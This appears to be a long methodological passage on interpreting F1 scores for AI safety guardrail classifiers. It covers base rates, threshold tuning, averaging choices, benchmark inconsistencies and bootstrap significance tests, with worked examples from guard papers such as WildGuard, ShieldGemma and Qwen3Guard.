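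Some papers from 2026 are clearer. Lin, You and colleagues write "pp", for percentage points, after their F1 gains and label their relative reduction as relative. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) gives plain differences, such as a 7.05-point rise in F1 (from 72.97 to 80.02) when a small model stops writing out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) mostly reports scores without calculating the gains. Its guard trained on ToxicChat gets an F1 of 83.69 on that dataset's test set, and the slower teacher model gets 82.30. Readers can express the difference as 1.4 points, a 1.7% relative gain or a 7.9% error reduction.

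### Turning a gain back into items

None of the three readings shows what the new classifier does differently. For that, it helps to go back to counts. Here are three ways to improve the earlier classifier from 0.80 to 0.84 on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts:

| Classifier | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 200 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
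| A | 880 | 120 | 215 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| B | 800 | 200 | 105 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| C | 750 | 250 | 36 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

A catches 80 more harmful prompts and raises 15 more false alarms. B catches the same number of harmful prompts as before and raises 95 fewer false alarms. C catches 50 fewer harmful prompts. An abstract could describe any of them as "5% better F1", so readers can't tell from an F1 gain published without precision and recall whether the guard catches more harmful prompts.

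Expressing the gain as a percentage reduction in error (1 − F1) doesn't help either. That reduction was 20% for A, B and C, but their total number of false positives and false negatives fell by 16%, 24% and 29% respectively. The percentages differ because 1 − F1 equals (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN), and the denominator changes along with the number of mistakes.

Hand (2020), in *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, offers a version of F1 with a plainer meaning, called F* ("F-star"):

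F* = F1 / (2 − F1) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 / (2 − F1) is the share of items the classifier correctly flagged, out of all items that are labelled harmful, flagged, or both. It is also the lowest recall that a given F1 allows, because recall is the same fraction without the false alarms in the denominator. Recall is therefore between 67% and 100% at an F1 of 0.80, and between 72% and 100% at an F1 of 0.84.

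For adversarial prompts, Rao and colleagues report only F1, which is 85.5 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 75% to 100% for WildGuard and from about 69% to 100% for GPT-4. These ranges overlap, so the F1 scores don't show which model catches more jailbreaks.

A rise in both precision and recall is better evidence than a rise in F1. *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio* (2014) points out that F1 gains often come from just one of the two, and that a system which improves on both is better however one weights them. But both can rise while a classifier flags more safe prompts than the original did. This happens with Classifier A, whose precision rises only from 0.800 to 0.804. By Hu's cost formula, if 5% of the traffic is harmful, A is an improvement only when a miss is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm.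 B is an improvement however one weights the two errors.

### Recovering the counts from a published table

Precision, recall and the number of harmful items are enough to reconstruct the counts:

TP = recall × harmful items

FP = TP × (1 / precision − 1)

Lin, You and colleagues report that F1 on WildGuardTest rose from 0.770 to 0.842. This is a gain of 7.2 points, a relative gain of 9.4%, or a 31% reduction in error (1 − F1). Recall rose from 0.663 to 0.863, while precision fell from 0.919 to 0.821. Their version of the test set has 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, so the guard caught about 651 harmful prompts, up from about 500, and raised about 142 false alarms, up from about 44.

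With this F1 gain, the guard catches 151 more harmful prompts but also raises 98 more false alarms, roughly tripling the FPR from 5% to 15%. Nearly all the new false alarms are on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The paper's separate figures for adversarial prompts imply that the guard now flags about 28% of these, up from about 7%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on who uses the chatbot, since people who write a lot of fiction or role-play would notice the extra false alarms.

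Reconstructing the counts can also reveal inconsistencies. The same paper's error analysis lists 34 false alarms and 291 misses for the original guard, but its results table implies about 44 and 254. Using the error analysis counts, the guard's F1 would have been 0.74 and the gain 10 points instead of 7. The table is probably right, because its precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with one another.

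If a paper gives accuracy but not precision and recall, the counts are still recoverable. Let E be the total number of mistakes, which is (1 − accuracy) × all items. Then

TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

The improved guard has an accuracy of 0.856 on 1,699 prompts, so E is about 245. TP is about 652, which matches the 651 above to within rounding. The number of misses is the number of harmful items minus TP, and the number of false alarms is E minus the misses.

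Real guards can also resemble classifier C. In the prompt-harm results in *RealGuard* (2026), Roblox Guard has a higher average F1 than WildGuard (79.9 vs. 77.8) but lower recall (83.6% vs. 90.5%). Switching from WildGuard to Roblox Guard for the two extra points of F1 would probably let more harmful prompts through.

*Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports its F1 gain better than most papers do. It gives its guard's lead over dedicated safety models as more than 10 "F1 points", notes that the models reached their scores at different false positive rates, and compares how many violations each one catches when it may flag at most 5% of safe items.

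## Checking the threshold, the share of harmful items and the averaging

A guard's F1 can change by tens of points while the guard stays the same, because F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful and on the guard's threshold. When a paper gives one figure for several test sets, that figure also depends on how the researchers averaged the scores.

### The share of harmful items

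The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged items plus the number of harmful items. If p is the base rate (the share of test items that are harmful), r the recall and f the FPR, then

F1 = 2pr / (pr + (1 − p)f + p)

The table below uses this formula for a guard with a recall of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Base rate | Where it occurs | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced test set | 0.95 | 0.92 |
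| 12.7% | ToxicChat, as most papers score it | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 7% | ToxicChat's full test half | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 3.4% | The sample of OpenAI's traffic that Markov and colleagues checked | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 1% | A hypothetical service | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The guard is equally good at telling harmful prompts from safe ones in every row. F1 falls because safe prompts increasingly outnumber harmful ones, so the same FPR produces more false alarms for each harmful prompt caught. This guard would need an FPR of about 0.1% to reach an F1 of 0.90 at a base rate of 1%.

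Two papers can report different scores on "ToxicChat" for this reason alone. Most papers use the 2,853 test prompts that people labelled. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, uses all 5,083, including those that an automatic filter classified as clearly harmless. These extra prompts are easy, so the real drop is probably smaller than in the table. If the guard flags 1% of them, its F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.78.

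The share of harmful prompts in a test set can also change which classifier scores higher. The strict and lenient classifiers from the first section both have an F1 of 0.80 when half the prompts are harmful. When 10% are harmful, the strict one scores 0.36 and the lenient one 0.65. When 90% are harmful, the strict one scores 0.93 and the lenient one 0.82. So whoever chooses that share partly decides whether strict or lenient classifiers score higher.

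A reader who has a guard's recall and FPR can put their own base rate into the formula. The result is only a rough forecast, since it assumes that real prompts are as hard to classify as the test prompts.

### What flagging everything scores

A classifier that flags every item has a recall of 1 and an FPR of 1. The formula then becomes

F1 = 2p / (p + (1 − p) + p) = 2p / (1 + p)

The F1 score from flagging every item is the baseline to beat, because reaching it takes no ability to recognise harm. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information about the items maximises its expected F1 by flagging all of them, however rare the harmful ones are.

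The next table applies the formula to the usual prompt benchmarks, using the counts from Rao and colleagues. It also includes the scores of two real guards from the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. It omits Aegis 2.0 because the number of harmful test prompts would have to come from the released file.

| Test set | Harmful / all prompts | Flag everything | ShieldGemma-27B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
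| ToxicChat | 362 / 2,853 | 22.5 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 522 / 1,680 | 47.4 | 80.5 | 72.1 |
| Aegis | 233 / 359 | 78.7 | 69.0 | 89.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 / 100 | 100 | 84.4 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 239 / 239 | 100 | 57.3 | 98.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 810 / 1,756 | 63.1 | 54.3 | 88.9 |
| Mean | | 68.6 | 69.7 | 86.6 |

Flagging every prompt gives an average F1 of 68.6, about a point less than ShieldGemma-27B. On Aegis, this approach scores higher than Llama Guard 3 (71.5), Llama Guard 4 (67.8) and the permissive mode of Qwen3Guard-8B (76.0). These guards are still far more useful than a filter that blocks every message. However, an F1 of 78 on ToxicChat is strong evidence that a guard can tell harmful prompts from safe ones, but the same score on Aegis is no evidence of this.

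A classifier that flags everything scores an F1 of 100 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain no safe prompts. On these sets, recall equals F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction, so ShieldGemma-27B's 57.3 on HarmBench means it caught 40% of the prompts. The two sets make up two sevenths of the average in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*.

Including the two all-harmful sets in the average changes the ranking of WildGuard-7B and NVIDIA's NemoGuard-8B. WildGuard leads by 85.8 to 82.9 across all seven benchmarks, but NemoGuard leads by 81.3 to 80.4 when those two sets are excluded. The HarmBench prompts that NemoGuard missed show a real weakness, but the seven-set average gives hidden extra weight to recall.

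### How the threshold affects F1

Many guards give each item a score between 0 and 1 and flag the items that score above a chosen threshold. The default threshold is usually 0.5, which is rarely the best choice for F1. Suppose the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 30% of the items with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Flagging one more item with score s then adds 2s to the numerator of F1 on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is therefore half of the best achievable F1, as Lipton and colleagues proved.

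The threshold that maximises F1 is half the best achievable F1, so it is 0.45 when the best achievable F1 is 0.90, 0.20 when it is 0.40, and never above 0.5. This threshold also depends on the rest of the test set, since adding safe items that are hard to recognise lowers the achievable F1 and therefore the threshold. A threshold that maximises F1 on a benchmark is adapted to that benchmark's mix of items, and there's no reason to expect it to suit the traffic of any particular deployment.

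Choosing the threshold on the test set inflates F1 in two ways. First, the chosen threshold partly fits chance quirks of the test items. This effect is usually small with thousands of items, but it can matter on a set the size of Aegis. Second, the threshold is adapted to the test set's base rate and labelling rules, using labels that a deployer wouldn't have. Choosing the threshold on validation data removes the first effect, but if those data come from the same source as the test set, the threshold is still adapted to that source.

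Tuning the threshold can raise F1 a lot. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) reports an experiment on an artificial dataset with few positive items, where the best F1 was 58.0 without tuning the threshold and 67.5 with it. The researchers drew 100,000 examples, so chance explains almost none of the difference.

### Default F1 and best-possible F1

F1 at a default threshold and the highest F1 at any threshold are different measures, and papers sometimes put them in the same table. *RigorLLM* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.5 for OpenAI's and Google's moderation services. *ShieldGemma* (2024) reports "optimal F1", apparently the best score on the test set, for models that output probabilities. It reports ordinary F1 for models that only answer yes or no, such as WildGuard.

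The abstract of *ShieldGemma* claims a lead of 4.3% over WildGuard. This is the difference in points between ShieldGemma-9B's average on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat (75.8) and WildGuard's (71.5), so it compares ShieldGemma's best-possible F1 with WildGuard's default F1. The lead comes entirely from OpenAI Moderation. On ToxicChat, ShieldGemma-9B is 1.4 points behind even at its best-possible F1. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists the same ShieldGemma scores, probably copied from *ShieldGemma*, without a note about the threshold.

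A published AUPRC can show how far the F1 at a default threshold is below the best F1. *ShieldGemma* reports an F1 of 0.254 and an AUPRC of 0.588 for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat. The caption of its results table calls this F1 optimal, but an AUPRC of 0.588 requires an optimal F1 of at least 0.46. If F is the highest F1 at any threshold, then precision at recall r is at most Fr / (2r − F) wherever that is between 0 and 1. The area under this limit is the maximum AUPRC, which is about 0.32 for an F of 0.254.

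So a different threshold would have nearly doubled the service's F1, if both numbers describe the same version of the service and the data. This is uncertain because the numbers come from earlier papers. A large gain from changing the threshold would fit the high precision and very low recall that Lin and colleagues measured for the service, since an overly strict threshold produces both.

### When tuning makes a guard flag everything

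Tuning every guard's threshold can fail badly, even though it seems fair. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces both a guard and a benchmark, FlexBench, which has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses rated on five levels of severity. FlexBench has three sets of labels based on these ratings. Strict labels count everything above "benign" as harmful, moderate labels count low-severity items as safe too, and loose labels count only the top two levels as harmful. The shares of harmful items are 50%, 37.5% and 25%, respectively.

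The thresholds of existing guards were tuned on separate validation data, once for each set of labels. With strict labels, this raised Llama Guard 3's F1 on prompts from 48.28 to 66.67. A guard that flags every prompt also scores 66.67 when half the prompts are harmful. The tuned guard almost certainly did this, so the 18-point gain doesn't show that it classifies prompts better.

WildGuard seems to have had the same problem on responses with moderate labels, where tuning lowered its F1 from 77.54 to 54.55. A classifier that flags everything gets the same score when 37.5% of responses are harmful. These failures also affect the comparison with the new guard because the main results table uses the tuned baselines, though Ding and colleagues do report the untuned scores in an appendix.

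The base rate also complicates their main finding. They call existing guards brittle because F1 changes so much between the three sets of labels. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts falls from 83.0 with strict labels to 67.1 with loose ones, even after tuning. But a guard with a recall of 83% and an FPR of 17% under both sets of labels would fall from 83 to 71 just because the base rate halves. Their own guard falls less, from 84.0 to 78.3, so the guards do differ, but much of Qwen3Guard's drop may not be due to brittleness.

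### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An alternative is to decide how many false alarms are acceptable and compare how much harm each guard catches within that limit. To calculate recall at 1% FPR:

1. Get a score from the guard for every test item.
2. Find the lowest threshold at which the guard flags no more than 1% of the safe items.
3. Report the share of harmful items that score above it.

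The result doesn't depend on the default threshold, and it doesn't change with the base rate as long as the safe and harmful items don't become easier or harder. AUPRC doesn't depend on the default threshold either, but it does change with the base rate, since a guard that ranks items at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the base rate.

Guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in recall at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Na compared a small classifier that outputs only labels with a larger guard that writes out its reasoning first. The small classifier's average F1 was 82.9, about the same as the reasoning guard's, but at 1% FPR its recall was 44.8%, against 10.1% for the reasoning guard.

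Those two guards also have different architectures, so reasoning may not be the cause. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) tests this more cleanly by running a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with and without reasoning. Averaged over nine prompt and response benchmarks, the model's recall at 1% FPR was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Yet reasoning improved accuracy, so reporting only accuracy would have favored the mode that does much worse under a strict limit on false alarms.

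Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In one of their examples, the model first gives a safe ToxicChat prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raises it to 99% as it reasons. If many safe prompts get scores like that, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the harmful prompts. At its default threshold, the reasoning mode flagged 15.3% of safe items and caught 76.9% of harmful ones. When limited to flagging 5% of safe items, it caught 46.0% of harmful ones, and at 3% it caught 32.2%.

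Recall also depends on where the score comes from. Chegini and colleagues normally used the probability the model gave to the word "unsafe" as the score. When they instead asked another model, QwQ-32B, to state its confidence as a number, its recall at 1% FPR without reasoning dropped from 30.6% to 10.0%. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so there may be no stated confidence that separates the top 1% of safe items from the rest.

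Recall at a fixed FPR requires scores, which some guards don't provide, and plenty of safe items. WildGuardTest has 946 safe prompts, so at 1% FPR the threshold depends on about nine of them. Aegis has 126, so the threshold depends on one. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench prompts include no safe items, so the measure can't be calculated on them. It also requires choosing an FPR. A limit of 1% is reasonable for a general chatbot, where most users are harmless, but a service for children might accept 5%.

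A deployer must also set the threshold before seeing the traffic. A threshold that gives 1% FPR on a benchmark may give 3% on real users' prompts, so the deployer should check it on a sample of those prompts.

### Kinds of average

"Average F1" can refer to an average over classes or over datasets. The main versions are:

- **F1 of the harmful class.** This is the F1 used so far, and it isn't an average at all.
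- **Macro-F1 over classes.** This is the mean of the harmful-class and safe-class F1 scores.
- **Mean over benchmarks.** Each test set counts equally, whatever its size.
- **Size-weighted mean.** Each test set counts in proportion to its number of items.

The choice between harmful-class F1 and macro-F1 can reverse a ranking. On Hu's balanced test sets, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of benign ones. Those rates imply a harmful-class F1 of about 0.67, the same as flagging everything. OLMo-2-7B, which missed over half of the harmful items but raised few false alarms, would get about 0.59. But OLMo's macro-F1 is much higher than Llama's, 0.64 to 0.44, because Llama recognised only 15% of benign items. Macro-F1 is the better summary here, although it too depends on the base rate.

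Some papers also use "macro-F1" for a mean over categories of harm, which gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Lipton and colleagues warn that if a classifier can't recognise a rare category, tuning its threshold for macro-F1 can make it assign that category very often. Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all categories and calculates a single F1, so it depends mostly on the common categories.

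The choice between a plain mean and a size-weighted mean can move an average by more than most published gains. WildGuard-7B's six scores in the table above have a plain mean of 86.6 and a size-weighted mean of 78.0. ToxicChat, one of its lowest-scoring sets, has 41% of the prompts but only a sixth of the weight in the plain mean. Each SimpleSafetyTests prompt counts about 29 times as much as a ToxicChat prompt in the plain mean.

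Both methods are defensible. Artificial Analysis gives its three test sets equal weight so that ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, doesn't dominate the average. Na uses size-weighted means within prompt harm, response harm and refusal, then takes the plain mean of the three. Neither method reflects how often each kind of prompt occurs in practice, because the sizes of the test sets are mostly an accident of how their makers collected them. Which method is used matters less than using the same one for all the scores being compared.

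### Qwen3Guard's two modes

Qwen3Guard-8B labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe, so choosing a mode is like choosing between two thresholds.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8B model an average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts, three points ahead of the best competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B. That average uses whichever mode scored better on each benchmark. The report discloses this by marking the average with an asterisk and underlining the scores it used, but no single mode achieves an average of 90.0.

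| Test set | Strict | Loose | Better of the two | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
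| Plain mean | 86.2 | 86.3 | 90.0 | 87.0 |
| Size-weighted mean | 78.7 | 83.3 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

With one mode for all seven benchmarks, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 or 86.3, slightly below PolyGuard. Its three-point lead comes from choosing the mode for each benchmark after seeing the scores. But in the size-weighted mean, calculated here from the prompt counts given earlier and 1,984 for Aegis 2.0, loose mode is three points ahead of PolyGuard and strict mode is behind it. So PolyGuard's slightly higher unweighted average doesn't show that it is the better guard.

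The Qwen Team switches modes because the benchmarks apply different safety policies. Aegis labels many borderline prompts as harmful, while OpenAI Moderation labels fewer of them that way. This is a good reason to offer two modes and publish both sets of scores. It's a weaker reason to average the better score on each benchmark, because the competing classifiers were tested under the same conflicting policies with a single setting.

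An experiment in the same report suggests that the third label helps only if the user chooses the right mode. The Qwen Team trained a version of the 4B model without the "controversial" label, and its scores on the seven benchmarks average 85.8. The version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is used for each benchmark.

A deployer who doesn't know which policy fits their service can expect an average F1 of about 86 on these benchmarks with either mode. One who does know can choose the mode that scores higher under that policy. On the two permissive benchmarks, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, loose mode averages 82.1 and strict mode 68.9. On the other five, strict mode averages 93.2 and loose mode 88.0.

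The tests by Ding and colleagues give a clearer idea of how much a wrong choice matters, because the prompts stay the same and only the labels change.

| FlexBench labels (prompts) | Strict mode | Loose mode | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 82.6 | 58.0 | 66.7 |
| Moderate | 71.4 | 64.7 | 54.5 |
| Loose | 54.8 | 66.7 | 40.0 |

Using the wrong mode lowers the score by 25 points with strict labels and by 12 with loose ones. With moderate labels, strict mode is better, but neither mode fits well. The practical solution is to label a few hundred prompts from the service under its own policy, then use half of them to choose the mode and the other half to measure recall and false positive rate.

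## Checking that the comparison is like for like and larger than chance

If a new guard model beats an old one by two F1 points on WildGuardTest, a reader needs to know three things before crediting the new method: whether both models were scored on the same test, whether chance could explain the gap, and what else differed between them.

### One benchmark name, several tests

In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) present T3, a detector that learns what ordinary safe prompts look like and flags anything that differs from them. To test it, they took the harmful items from each benchmark but the safe items from a separate pool of general-purpose prompts. For WildGuardMix, they also counted adversarial prompts as positives.

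These choices change the task. WildGuardMix is hard partly because many of its harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. General instructions don't resemble harmful prompts, so a detector can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. T3 has an advantage here because the safe test prompts come from the same sources as its training data. If the positives include every adversarial prompt, many of them are harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, as are about half of the adversarial prompts in WildGuardTrain. A guard that correctly passes one of these would be marked wrong.

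The safe pool may itself contain harmful prompts. According to an appendix, a quarter of it comes from HH-RLHF, which is also the source of the Aegis test prompts, most of which are harmful. Unless Ganguly and colleagues filtered the HH-RLHF prompts, some of the "safe" items are harmful, and guards that correctly flag them look worse than they are.

Their F1 is also the highest at any threshold. A T3 score on WildGuardMix therefore can't be compared with an ordinary F1 on WildGuardTest.

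F1 scores can also differ in which class they treat as positive. OR-Bench measures how often guards flag safe prompts that merely look harmful, and the version in *Trust the Typical* has 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones. Five baselines have an F1 of exactly 0.8333 on this version. A classifier that labels every prompt positive would get the same score if safe prompts are the positive class, but 0.44 if toxic prompts are. The F1 column therefore appears to measure how well each method recognises safe prompts.

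### Who ran the baseline

A baseline's score can also depend on who ran it. Rao and colleagues give GPT-4 an F1 of 87.9 for prompt harm on WildGuardTest, while Liu and colleagues give it 79.7. Both papers give WildGuard 88.9, so its lead over GPT-4 is 1.0 point in the first and 9.2 points in the second.

Rao and colleagues tried several instructions for GPT-4 and kept the one that worked best. Liu and colleagues used their own instructions. When GPT-4 refused to process an item, as it did for about a quarter of their requests, they counted the refusal as a harmful verdict. Those refusals are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 classifies prompts when it answers, though they would matter to someone who wanted to use it as a guard.

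Different versions of a test set can produce similar gaps. GuardReasoner-8B scores 78.8 on ToxicChat in its own paper, by Liu and colleagues, and 74.8 in the results of Islam and colleagues. The likely reason is that Liu and colleagues used only the prompts that people labelled, while Islam and colleagues used all 5,083. Islam and colleagues don't highlight this, but readers can infer it from their published rates. Precision and recall give the number of false alarms, and dividing that by the false positive rate gives about 4,700 safe prompts, which fits only the full set.

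### The HoloAegis revision

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HoloAegis*, fixed several problems of this kind in their own work. HoloAegis turns a prompt into a vector with an existing embedding model, then compares it with the centres of clusters of safe and unsafe examples. The first version of the paper compared it with averages copied from other papers. For the second version, from September 2026, they made these changes:

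- They ran ShieldGemma-2B and WildGuard-7B on exactly the same frozen test items as HoloAegis.
- They set the thresholds on 15% of the training data, without touching the test sets.
- They reran the experiments and replaced a table whose numbers they couldn't trace to any record.
- They added 95% bootstrap intervals, based on 500 resamples.

The new comparison uses AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random safe one. XSTest, in the second row, tests whether a guard distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

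| Test set | Items | HoloAegis | ShieldGemma-2B | WildGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 1,500 | 0.962 | 0.862 | 0.963 |
| XSTest | 225 | 0.625 | 0.798 | 0.982 |
| HarmBench | 320 | 0.987 | 0.340 | 0.789 |

Li and colleagues now present HoloAegis as good at some tasks and poor at others, which these results support. The comparison still isn't entirely even, because HoloAegis gets its cluster centres from labelled examples in each benchmark, while WildGuard had no labelled examples from HarmBench. The intervals are also for each guard's score separately, but a claimed gain needs an interval for the difference between the scores.

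### The paired bootstrap

A test set is one sample of the prompts that its makers could have collected, and another sample would have produced a somewhat different gap. The paired bootstrap estimates how different by drawing new samples from the existing one:

1. For every test item, record the label and both classifiers' predictions.
2. Draw items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the test set. Some items will appear several times and others not at all. Keep each item's two predictions together.
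3. Calculate both F1 scores on the new sample and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval for the gap.

If the interval for the difference in F1 excludes zero, the choice of test items is unlikely to explain the gap. A sample with many hard prompts lowers both guards' scores, and keeping their predictions together lets most of that effect cancel in the subtraction. The interval for the difference can therefore exclude zero even when the guards' separate intervals overlap, so overlapping intervals don't show that two guards are equally good.

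If the test set contains families, such as a prompt with its rewrites and translations, step 2 should draw whole families. Treating fifty translations of one request as independent items makes the interval too narrow.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is simpler and looks only at the items on which exactly one classifier is right. Let b be the number that only the first classifier gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. If the two have the same error rate, each of these items is like a coin toss, and b and c should be about equal. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least this unevenly. For more than about 25 tosses, a good approximation comes from comparing

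z = (|b − c| − 1) / √(b + c)

with the normal distribution, where a z above 1.96 means a p-value below 0.05.

McNemar's test compares error rates, so it can't show whether a difference in F1 is larger than chance. For example, one classifier might have 200 misses and 200 false alarms on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe prompts, while another has 100 misses and 300 false alarms on the same prompts. Both make 400 mistakes, so b equals c and the test finds no difference, but their F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.82. The test also doesn't measure the size of a difference. It is more useful when applied separately to the harmful prompts, where it compares recall, and to the safe prompts, where it compares FPR.

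### Is one point on WildGuardTest more than chance?

WildGuard's 88.9 against GPT-4's 87.9 makes a good example. An exact answer requires both models' predictions for every prompt, but a few assumptions show what the answer depends on:

- The test set has 754 harmful and 971 safe prompts. These counts fit the error rates that Islam and colleagues publish for it.
- Each model has about as many misses as false alarms.
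- The prompts are independent of one another.

WildGuard then has 84 misses and 83 false alarms, and GPT-4 has 91 misses and 92 false alarms. The one-point gap comes from a difference of 16 mistakes on 1,725 prompts. Whether chance could explain that difference depends on how many mistakes the two models have in common.

| Mistakes in common | Only WildGuard right | Only GPT-4 right | 95% interval for the gap, in points | McNemar p-value |
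|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (as expected if unrelated) | 165 | 149 | −1.3 to 3.4 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 83 | 67 | −0.6 to 2.6 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 33 | 17 | 0.1 to 2.0 | 0.03 |

The intervals come from a formula that approximates the bootstrap. Let D be the denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, which is about 1,508 for both models. Correcting a miss raises F1 by about (2 − F1) / D, and removing a false alarm raises it by about F1 / D. If exactly one model is right on h harmful prompts and s safe ones, the standard error of the gap is about

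√(h × (2 − F1)² + s × F1²) / D

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The table assumes that h and s are about equal.

The models would have to share roughly 145 of WildGuard's 167 mistakes (87%) for the gap to be statistically significant. They probably share more mistakes than unrelated models would, because WildGuard learned mostly from GPT-4's labels, but an 87% overlap would be remarkable. The one-point lead is therefore weak evidence that WildGuard is better than GPT-4 at this task, but much stronger evidence that it isn't far behind, since even the widest interval rules out a deficit of more than 1.3 points. That supports the more modest claim by Rao and colleagues that WildGuard matches GPT-4.

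The real interval could well be wider, because some WildGuardTest prompts may be rewrites of one another. The two models would also disagree on more items than the table assumes if one tends to miss harmful items and the other tends to raise false alarms.

### How far one item moves F1

SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts. A guard that catches all of them gets an F1 score of 100, one that misses a single prompt gets 99.50, and one that misses two gets 98.99. These are the scores of the 3B, 8B and 1B GuardReasoner models, respectively, so each model is ahead of the next by only one prompt.

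F1 isn't much steadier on a test set with 100 harmful prompts and some safe ones. With 80 true positives, 20 misses and 20 false alarms, F1 is 80.0. Correcting one miss raises it to 80.6, and removing one false alarm raises it to 80.4, so correcting two prompts raises F1 by about one point. The 95% margin around the 80.0 is about six points either way, compared with about 1.7 for WildGuard's score on WildGuardTest.

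### Variation between training seeds

The bootstrap treats both classifiers as fixed. But training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which are determined by a number called the seed. Retraining the same guard with another seed gives a slightly different guard with a different F1. A paper that claims a better method, and not just one better model, has to show that the F1 gap is larger than this variation.

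Islam and colleagues trained each of their guards with three seeds. For LR-GUARD, which reasons without writing out the steps, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.15 and 1.05 points, depending on the training and test sets. So a half-point gain from a single run of each method could easily come from the seed. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the measured one, or six times as large.

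Random seeds and the choice of test items each add chance variation to a score. On ToxicChat, LR-GUARD leads its teacher, a guard called ARBITER that writes out its reasoning, by 1.4 points. Both have a standard deviation of about 0.4 over three seeds, so seeds alone would rarely produce such a gap. But ToxicChat has only 362 harmful test prompts, so each score has a margin of error of about three points. Whether the gap would hold on a new sample of prompts depends on how often the two guards disagree.

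Researchers can account for both by training each method with several seeds, averaging the F1 of its runs within each bootstrap sample, and subtracting one method's average from the other's. Ideally each bootstrap sample also redraws the seeds, though this is crude with only three. Researchers shouldn't compare their best seed with someone else's only run.

### What else could explain a gain from reasoning

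Even a gap that is clearly larger than chance doesn't show what caused it. For example, Liu and colleagues attribute much of GuardReasoner's lead over older guards to its written reasoning, but several other things changed too.

- **Base model.** GuardReasoner-8B starts from Llama 3.1 8B and WildGuard from the older Mistral 7B.
- **Data.** WildGuard trained on WildGuardTrain alone. GuardReasoner added training data from Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, and test sets from all three count towards its average.
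- **Schedule.** GuardReasoner had three passes through the data, then a second stage of training on examples it sometimes got wrong.

Na tried to isolate the effect of the reasoning. GuardReasoner's public corpus has 127,465 examples, each with labels and a reasoning trace written by GPT-4o. Na trained one version of Llama-3.2-1B on this corpus to write the reasoning and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both versions used the same base model, examples, optimiser and single pass through the data. Over three seeds, the version with reasoning averaged 81.35 and the version with labels alone averaged 81.42.

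The difference of 0.07 points is not evidence that reasoning does harm. The standard deviations were at most 0.4, so the 95% interval for the effect of reasoning runs from about −1.0 to +0.8 points. This interval accounts for variation between seeds but not for the choice of test items. It is consistent with a small benefit from reasoning, but not with one of several points.

LeanGuard, Na's small label-only classifier, is a 395-million-parameter encoder that processes the text in one pass. It averaged 82.90 ± 0.26 (standard deviation over three seeds), while GuardReasoner-1B scored 82.05 when Na ran it with the same scoring code. The two guards also differ in architecture and pretraining, so Na is right to claim only that a small classifier is enough to match a reasoning guard of that size.

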